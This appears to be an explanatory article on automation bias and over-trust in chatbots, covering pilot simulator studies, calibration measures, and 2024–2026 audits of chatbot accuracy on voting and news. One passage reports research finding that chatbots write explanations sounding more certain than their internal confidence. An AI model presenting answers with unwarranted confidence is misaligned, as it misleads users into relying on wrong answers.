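# Why people over-trust fluent AI chatbots: automation bias and the expectation of infallibility in fiction and practice

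## What over-trust in a chatbot is and how it is measured

Over-trust in a chatbot means trusting it more than its accuracy on the task warrants. Someone who over-trusts a chatbot may copy a wrong dosage or cite a court case that does not exist, often without noticing the error, because the wrong answer reads as well as a correct one. In the 1990s, psychologists studied a similar problem in pilots using cockpit computers, and much of the vocabulary that researchers now apply to chatbots comes from that work.

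The chatbots discussed here are programs that answer in conversation using a large language model, which learns from a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. The model builds a reply by choosing likely words, or pieces of words, one after another. On subjects that the training text covers well, the likely continuation is usually true. Where the training text is thin or contradictory, the model still produces well-formed sentences, and their grammar may give no sign that they are guesses. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact. Developers have added web search and longer step-by-step reasoning, which catch some of these errors, but a fluent answer (well formed and easy to read) can still be false.

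The difficulty of a question is a poor guide to whether a chatbot will answer it correctly. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged". The systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still made mistakes on tasks that look easier, such as counting the objects in a picture. The specific weaknesses change with each generation of models, but seeing a chatbot solve a hard problem still gives people less reason than they might think to trust it on an easy one.

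### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust in a chatbot is the belief that it will be right or helpful, while reliance is what the user then does with its answer, such as adopting it. The standard definition of trust in automation comes from a 2004 paper by Lee and See, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) also uses it. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. According to Lee and See, design should aim for trust that matches what the system can do, so that people rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong.

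People can rely on a system that they do not trust much. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable at predicting behaviour but still preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. Conversely, a user who thinks highly of a chatbot can still check its answer because a mistake would be serious.

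In a 1997 paper on how people work with automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when managers or designers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it. Chatbot researchers usually use the terms over-reliance, which means adopting the system's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting the answer when it is right.

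Disuse is sometimes reasonable. Parasuraman and Riley traced much of it to false alarms, which become common when designers overlook how rare the event is. Suppose a fire detector catches 99% of fires and goes off in 1% of checks where there is no fire. If there is a real fire in only one check in a thousand, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. An operator who starts to ignore the alarm is right that it is usually false, but ignoring it will be a mistake when there is a real fire.

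Automation bias is a narrower idea than over-trust. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), used the term for errors people make when they treat an automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice when other information would have contradicted it.

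### The cockpit experiments

The clearest measurement of both errors came from an experiment by Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her colleagues, in which 80 undergraduates flew eight short trials on a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

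Across the eight trials there were 100 events, and the experimenters had set the aid to fail on twelve of them. For six events, the aid displayed no message. For the other six, it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and one student followed none.

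These students underrated the aid but still over-relied on it heavily. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, they put its reliability in announcing events at about 81% on average, when it was actually 94%. They underrated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much. Researchers using only a questionnaire would therefore have concluded that the students trusted the aid too little.

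Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) state in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. This is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the NASA report shows that participants with the aid did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 without it. The reported averages imply that participants with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve rigged ones. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how serious those six extra mistakes would be in a real aircraft.

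Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" printed beside every instruction made a measurable difference. Telling students that they must verify each instruction did not reliably help either. They followed 3.31 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training. Only explaining the two kinds of error, with advice on how to prevent them, lowered the number, to 2.59. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

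The students who followed advice that the gauges contradicted might have seen the gauges and discounted them, or might never have looked. Skitka tested this with written scenarios that showed readers both sources. In one, a flight computer recommends shutting down one engine while the gauges show that the other engine is failing, and 70 students chose which source to follow under varying stated reliabilities. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. In a version about a car, with 69 other students, it was −0.01. When the reliabilities were explicit, people in the engine scenario mostly followed whichever source was more often right. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came mainly from a failure to check. That is a reasonable reading, although students answering on paper have plenty of time and don't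 have to operate a joystick.

Professional pilots made the same mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. During preparation, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine in response to the false message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

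Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reported that some pilots in these studies justified the shutdown by recalling several indicators of a fire that had not been present. She called this phantom memory. Asking people whether they checked may therefore be an unreliable way to measure over-reliance. Mosier also reported that pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors, though this is a correlation and may only mean that careful people feel accountable.

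Jovchevski and colleagues note that in the 1998 study the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. This seems to conflict with *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026), which draws on automation research to suggest that novices rely too much on AI tutors and experts too little. Probably no single rule about expertise holds across tasks.

An important difference when applying these cockpit results to chatbots is that the students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid. A chatbot's user usually has no such reference in view and must go elsewhere to check, which takes longer and may require knowledge the user lacks.

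### The measures

Most measures of trust start with a user's estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. The simplest measure subtracts the chatbot's accuracy from the user's average confidence. A user who averages 90% confidence in a chatbot that is right 75% of the time over-trusts it by 15 percentage points. A negative difference means under-trust. Researchers also compare the user's confidence in an answer with the model's own confidence, and call the difference the calibration gap. They have measured this gap for chatbots.

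Comparing average confidence with average accuracy can hide over-trust, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a user is 90% confident in half of a chatbot's answers and 60% confident in the other half, and the chatbot is right 80% of the time in each half. The user's mean confidence is 75%, only 5 points below the chatbot's accuracy, even though the user was 10 points too confident in the first half and 20 points too doubtful in the second.

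Expected calibration error (ECE) removes the cancelling. It measures calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the distance between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf_b is the mean confidence in those answers. For the user just described, ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The result depends somewhat on how the researcher draws the bins, and bins with few answers make it noisy.

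A user can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination, and its usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots correct acceptances against false ones at every possible confidence cut-off. The AUC is the chance that the user was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The user above scores 0.5 because they were highly confident in the same proportion of right answers as of wrong ones.

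A user can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers but be badly calibrated. For example, a timid user who gives every right answer a 60% chance of being correct and every wrong answer a 50% chance has an AUC of 1.

Measures of reliance are based on users' behaviour. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejects.

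### Two readers of one chatbot

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Reader A accepts every answer. Reader B rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 4 of the 80 right ones.

Suppose also that Reader A is 80% confident in every answer. Reader B accepts 84 answers, of which 76 are right, and is about 90% confident in each. B rejects the other 16, of which 4 are right, and is 25% confident in each. Reader B's average confidence over all 100 answers is therefore also 80%.

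| Measure | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 20 of 20 = 100% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
| Under-reliance | 0 of 80 = 0% | 4 of 80 = 5% |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.5 | 0.775 |

The two readers have the same average trust, and both look ideal by that measure. Expected calibration error does not distinguish them either, because each reader's confidence matches the chatbot's actual accuracy within every bin. They differ only in discrimination and in the reliance rates. Reader A knows how good the chatbot is in general but does not know which answers are wrong.

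Counting accepted answers is not enough to tell whether a reader over-trusts a chatbot. A reader who rejected 16 answers at random would accept 84, the same number as Reader B, but would on average reject about 13 right answers and only about 3 wrong ones.

Whether Reader B is better off than Reader A depends on the situation. If B simply discards the answers B rejects, B ends up with 76 right answers and 8 wrong ones, while A has 80 right and 20 wrong. A's habit may be sensible for trivia, since it saves the effort of judging each answer, but it is not sensible for drug doses. The over-reliance rate is also a poor guide to harm unless the chatbot's accuracy is reported with it. Someone who accepts everything from a chatbot that is right 99 times in 100 has an over-reliance rate of 100% but makes only one mistake per 100 answers.

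A user may also agree with a wrong answer because they already held the same view. One solution is to record the user's judgment before showing the system's. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment of this type by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and made a correct one wrong in 38. Those 38 cases, about 7% of the assisted estimates, are over-reliance in a strict sense.

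### Is over-trust the cause?

The natural explanation of automation bias is that people think too highly of the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, linked both automation bias and complacency, the poor monitoring of automated systems, to over-trust in the system's proper functioning. A belief that automated systems perform almost without error, which psychologists call the perfect automation schema, would produce such over-trust. Skitka and Mosier put more weight on saved effort, arguing that people use the aid as a shortcut whatever they think of it. Skitka's students estimated the aid's reliability at 81% when it was actually 94%, which supports this explanation. But students who believed that following the aid improved their accuracy made more errors of both kinds, so beliefs mattered too.

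Romeo and Conti examined 35 peer-reviewed experiments from 2015 to 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. They found that neither over-trust nor limited attention alone explains automation bias. It also depends on users' knowledge of AI, their professional expertise and thinking style, how their trust developed over time, how complex any explanation accompanying the output is, and how much work checking takes. The last factor matters for chatbots because their answers can be laborious to verify. Romeo and Conti's search terms favoured studies of professionals, and they excluded conference papers, where much of the research on chatbots appears. Their conclusion is therefore more likely to hold for a radiologist using a diagnostic aid than for a teenager using a chatbot for homework.

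Jovchevski and colleagues, philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology, apply both explanations, but to different cases. In weak automation bias, the user follows the output without consulting available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, the user has looked at that evidence and follows the output anyway. Skitka's simulator results seem to show mostly weak bias, while the paper's example of strong bias is the pathologists who abandoned correct estimates. The paper also cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which people saw another player's record and then decided whether to cooperate with that player. Among participants who thought the other player very likely to defect, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as AI-generated recommended it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

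A sceptic could argue that strong automation bias is often sensible, since a pathologist who is unsure of an estimate and has seen the AI do well has a reason to switch. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that over-trust depends on the system's actual abilities, not on the user's self-confidence. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant is creditworthy but isn't very confident, and knows that the scoring system was trained on too few people with irregular incomes. If the officer still defers to the system's high-risk label and the label is wrong, low self-confidence does not excuse the decision.

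The loan case is convincing because the officer knows of a specific flaw. Without such knowledge the reply is weaker, because a policy of deferring can be right on average and still produce some bad outcomes. A bad outcome therefore does not by itself prove over-trust. The pathologists' results are also inconclusive, since chance could easily produce a difference of 38 harmful switches to 29 helpful ones.

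The paper argues that weak automation bias is negligent, at least where a mistake could hurt someone. In the strong form, it argues, users give up some of their autonomy, because they act against their own assessment and may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. They also fail in a duty to exercise human judgment when the stakes are high. The paper allows that deference may be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that they cannot verify, or cannot verify in a reasonable amount of time.

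It also limits the term automation bias to cases where contrary evidence was accessible, meaning that someone with the expertise the role requires could have recognised it with due effort. A lawyer who files a case citation invented by a chatbot shows automation bias, because the lawyer could have looked the case up in a minute. A patient who believes a chatbot's wrong answer about a rare drug interaction has over-relied on it in the statistical sense, but does not show automation bias if they had no means of checking the answer.

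## How accurate chatbots are and how accurate people think they are

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared how often chatbots were right with how often people who read their answers expected them to be right. The three models it tested are now old, and newer systems make far fewer mistakes, so its accuracy figures no longer describe the chatbots in use. Its findings about readers may be less outdated, because they concern how people judge an explanation on a subject they know little about.

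### The calibration gap

The three models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, a small version of GPT-4o, and Google's PaLM 2. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of 14,042 exam questions that range from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions.

The researchers needed to measure each model's confidence, which users normally can't see. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the probability of the letter the model chose as its confidence. The trivia questions had no lettered options, so the researchers showed GPT-4o mini its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

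The researchers then chose about 350 questions for each model, with roughly equal numbers on which the model had low, middling and high confidence. They recruited 301 adults in the United States online and showed each of them 40 questions. In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the model's ordinary explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
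|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People's confidence in GPT-3.5's answers differed from its actual accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average, while the model's own confidence differed by about 10 points. People's error on the multiple-choice questions was mostly overconfidence. On the trivia questions the gap was small, and the model was somewhat underconfident.

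The participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were not reliably better at judging the answers.

The choice of questions makes some of this over-trust look larger than it is. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a broader sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment, because the researchers had deliberately included many on which it was unsure. A participant who assumed that the chatbot was right 85% of the time would have judged its general ability well but still looked overconfident by 22 points. The difference was smaller for GPT-3.5, which scored 63% on the whole collection and 55% in the experiment. It was negligible for PaLM 2, at 51% and 50%, yet people's calibration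 error was largest with that model. So the selection of questions can't explain all of the overconfidence. It also affects the AUC less, because the AUC doesn't depend on whether people's confidence was too high or too low overall.

### Longer answers and franker ones

In a second experiment, the researchers showed the other 179 participants explanations worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, at three lengths. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together (the answer is their velocity). Some participants read a paragraph of physics supporting the answer, some read about a sentence, and some read only that the model was sure, or was not sure, that the answer was velocity. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

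People had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in bare statements. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the evidence favoured no difference by about four to one.

The wording also had a strong effect. People had less confidence in an answer that expressed uncertainty, whichever model had written it. The researchers then estimated what would happen if a chatbot's wording always reflected its internal confidence, by keeping only the cases from the second experiment in which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less and "sure" when it was above 75%.

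In those cases, people's calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 0.150, compared with 0.264 with ordinary explanations, and their AUC was 0.694, compared with 0.589. Both measures also improved for the other two models. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

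It is unclear why a model whose internal confidence is fairly accurate would write explanations that hide it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that, after giving an answer, a model may continue with the text most likely to follow, which is usually a defence of that answer.

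### Accuracy in 2026

Questions about voting are a useful test of a chatbot's everyday accuracy because they have definite answers and many people ask them. They are also harder than they look, because the rules vary by state and sometimes by county, and change from one election to the next. A model's training text therefore contains many outdated deadlines.

Chatbots used to answer election questions very badly. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test from early 2024 in which a majority of the testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows.

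By June 2026 the results were much better. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested the free versions of six chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation. They asked 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, with web search switched on. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. The questions and standards differed from those of the 2024 test, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but those differences alone can't explain the fall in inaccurate answers from about half to about an eighth.

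The authors count only the 12% as answers that could seriously mislead a voter. That figure may be too low, because under their own criteria an answer was incomplete if a voter who followed it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away at the polls. But they chose the ten states partly because voting rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, so the results are probably worse than they would be for the whole country.

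A larger test followed in October, shortly before the midterm elections. It was commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder, Gardner, described the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as their questions. In the October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

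About a third of Claude's answers on voting were outdated or inaccurate, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products answered about the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7% outdated or inaccurate answers.

National Public Radio (NPR) asked the companies about the findings for McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises their replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had collected some answers through its interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved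 Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI said a different test, in which NPR's reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, did not represent how voters use ChatGPT.

Anthropic's objection is fair in principle, and it also applies to the June test, in which de la Fuente and colleagues used developer interfaces for every chatbot except Meta's. But the products ranked in a similar order in that test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

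One possible reason for such differences is the information each company supplies to its chatbot. OpenAI announced in an October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now draws on voting information that the group Democracy Works compiles with election officials. This can hardly be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's model had already come first in June.

### Audits of news answers

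In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) coordinated the best-known audit of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Staff at 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers from four assistants. According to EBU (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, which the BBC/EBU toolkit based on the audit defines as something that could materially mislead the user. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20% of the answers, and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31%.

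When the broadcasters evaluated the assistants' answers in June and July 2025, Google's Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. The EBU was still citing the figures a year later (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), although the companies had replaced many of their models by then.

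Chatbots did even worse in a test by the company Forum AI, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026). Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about current affairs. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

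| Source | Answers tested | Broader count | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | News, evaluated June–July 2025 | 45% with a significant issue | 20% with major accuracy problems |
| Bloomberg Government | Elections, published May 2026 | 90% failing on accuracy, bias or sources | Nearly 36% with a factual error |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules, June 2026 | 29% incomplete, outdated or wrong | 12% outdated or wrong |
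| Gardner | Voting rules, October 2026 | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate | 5.9% able to mislead a voter |

In every row the broader count is more than twice the narrower one. Headlines usually give the broader count, and a reader who takes 45% or 90% to be the share of false answers will think chatbots are much worse than they are, since a true answer can still have a bad source. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that only false answers cause problems. A voter who gets a correct but incomplete answer may still turn up without the right identification.

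A chatbot's error rate also means little unless you compare it with the error rate of what people would use instead. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Both that article and Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026) report that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. Someone who switches from chatbots to search engines to avoid mistakes could end up worse informed, at least on this kind of question.

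### Where the errors are

A chatbot's accuracy varies with the language, the place and the day. In the June test, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. All six chatbots did worse in Spanish, and Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. A Spanish speaker who judges a chatbot by its English results will therefore expect better answers than they get.

The British charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many of the answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some gave outdated rules as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. In a few cases, a chatbot's answer to the same question changed materially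 over the ten weeks, so finding an answer correct once does not show that later answers will be correct.

The June test also showed that a chatbot can do well on one kind of election question and badly on a closely related one. Besides the practical questions, de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims, for example about rigged voting machines. The chatbots usually refuted the claims, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. Fact-checkers have covered such rumours extensively, which probably makes them easier for a chatbot than one state's deadline for postal votes. Muse Spark rarely endorsed a false claim, but it twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

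Even when a chatbot answers correctly, the user may have no easy way to check the answer. The States United Democracy Center, a US organisation that works with state officials on elections, found that technically accurate answers had become more common, but that chatbots often relied on crowdsourced websites and failed to direct voters to official ones.

### What people say about chatbots

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 American adults, 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% said they used them every day. Searching for information was the most common purpose, at 42% of all adults. (NPR reported this as 42% of chatbot users, but the share among users is about 86%.) A fifth of adults had used chatbots for medical advice and 13% for news. Many people also get AI answers without going to a chatbot, since 60% said they read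 the AI summaries at the top of search results.

Across six countries, the share of people who use generative AI every week also rose, from 18% to 34% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025). *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reported a similar finding for news from a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

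Americans' general opinion of AI is much less favourable. In the Pew survey, 40% expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one, while 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. But few people thought that chatbots made them less informed. Of all adults, 28% said that using chatbots helped how informed they were and 5% said that it hurt. Among chatbot users, the figures are about 57% and 10%.

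Direct questions about trust are rarer. For news, The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives figures from the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. Of those who actively use AI for news, 44% trusted the news it generated, but only 4% regularly clicked through to the original sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. The two surveys probably used different questions. In both, most users did not report regularly opening the sources, so they would have had to find any mistakes another way.

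Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots at all. For the Pew report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) also asked non-users for their reasons. Lack of interest was the most common, but majorities also cited possible inaccuracy. Some of these people may trust chatbots too little, particularly if they last tried one in 2023 or 2024, or know them only from news stories about their mistakes.

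### How low trust and high reliance fit together

Part of the apparent contradiction arises because the national figures include the doubts of people who don't use chatbots, who made up half of the adults in the Pew survey. This can't be the full explanation, because adults under 30, who are among the heaviest users, were also the most pessimistic about AI. Among them, 48% expected it to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

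Another part comes from the questions in the opinion polls. They mostly ask whether AI will be good for society and whether its makers are responsible. A person can reasonably answer those questions one way and still judge differently whether a particular answer, such as one about a train timetable, is correct, which is the judgment a user relies on.

Even someone who doubts the answers themselves may have good reason to use them unchecked. Suppose a user thinks that an answer has a probability p of being right, that acting on a wrong answer would cost L, and that checking it would cost C and would always reveal a mistake. Checking is then worthwhile only if

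(1 − p) × L > C

A user who believes a chatbot is right 80% of the time asks it when a shop closes. A wrong answer would lead to a wasted trip of 10 minutes, and checking would take 3. The expected loss from not checking is 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes, so it makes sense not to check, even though the user expects one answer in five to be wrong. Checking a voting deadline might also take 3 minutes, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer would be worse than losing 15 minutes. Most people would consider losing their vote far worse than that, so they make a mistake if they carry the habit of not checking over from shop hours to deadlines.

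When users can't check a chatbot's answers, distrust is of little practical help unless they know which answers to distrust. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The model's overall accuracy was about 50%, so participants had some sense of where it was weak, but they knew too little to do better. When the model's wording matched its confidence, they could see more clearly that an answer was doubtful, but they still did not know the right one and answered no more accurately.

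This resembles Skitka's flight simulator study, in which students underestimated the automated aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Those students, however, had accurate gauges in front of them. For people without a better source, following a chatbot they only half trust can be the best choice available. Researchers can't distinguish these two situations with a survey of trust alone.

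In June 2026, Anchor Change, a newsletter whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, reported a poll of voters who had used AI for political information or might do so. Of these, 43% wanted it for checking facts and 44% wanted it for summaries. People who use a chatbot to check other sources may be less likely to check its answers elsewhere.

### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

The 13.9% error rate in the October voting test was an average over seven products. A Claude user who relied on it would have expected less than half the actual number of errors, and a ChatGPT user would have expected too many. An average over different kinds of question is misleading in the same way. People can make this mistake without seeing a published figure, because they form their own average from experience.

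Suppose that 95% of a user's questions are easy and the chatbot gets 99% of them right, while it gets only 60% of the hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.97

A user who has kept careful count and believes that the chatbot is right 97% of the time does not over-trust it on average. But if the user expects the same accuracy on hard questions, where the chatbot is right 60% of the time, they over-trust it by 37 percentage points. Hard questions are often the important ones, since people need less help with easy ones.

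Experience can make over-trust worse. Laplace's rule, a common way to estimate a success rate, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. After 30 correct answers out of 30, it gives 31/32, or about 97%. But the rule assumes that the next question is similar to the earlier ones. If those were about recipes and spelling, the estimate has little support for a question about how two drugs interact. Similarly, seeing a chatbot refute a rumour about voting machines gives a voter little evidence that it will get a registration deadline right.

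Improving a chatbot can also increase this kind of over-trust. If an earlier version got 90% of the easy questions right and the same 60% of the hard ones, its overall accuracy would be about 88%. A user who relied on that average would over-trust it by about 28 points on hard questions, compared with 37 for the newer version. The user would also be more likely to see the earlier version make mistakes. The chance of seeing no mistakes in 20 easy questions would be 12%, compared with 82% for the newer version.

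The newer version is still much better, making about 30 mistakes in 1,000 questions compared with the earlier version's 115. But 20 of those 30 are now on hard questions, where users are least able to anticipate mistakes from past experience.

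## How fluent and confident wording passes for accuracy

A user who hasn't tried a chatbot on a particular kind of question has little to judge except the answer itself. If they also don't know the subject, they can't assess the content, but they can tell how well it reads. Psychologists have studied how ease of reading affects belief since long before chatbots existed, mostly using single sentences.

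### Why easy reading feels like truth

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. A sentence takes less effort to read if the reader has seen it before, if its words are common or if the print is clear. Readers notice that a sentence is easy to read but often not why. Because familiar things are easy to process, an easy sentence tends to feel familiar. Familiar statements have usually turned out to be true, so readers take that feeling as a sign that the sentence is true.

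In Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino's classic 1977 experiment, students rated 60 plausible trivia statements in each of three sessions, held two weeks apart. Some statements were true and some false, and students rated how likely each was to be true on a seven-point scale. Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the other 40 were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new ones barely changed. Repetition raised the ratings of false statements as well as true ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The effect is modest, since half a point on this scale moves a statement from about neutral to slightly more likely true than false.

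Repeating a statement makes it easier to read, but a student might also half remember it and assume that it came from somewhere reliable. Reber and Schwarz (1999) avoided this problem by showing each statement once, in a colour that was easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to believe statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the colour was easy to read. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) varied the wording instead, and found that readers thought "woes unite foes" described human behaviour more accurately than "woes unite enemies". The advantage of rhyme shrank when the researchers told readers to separate content from style.

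Knowing the subject protects people less than one might expect. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a false statement, such as that the pleated skirt worn by Scots is called a sari, made it more believable even to people who knew the right answer.

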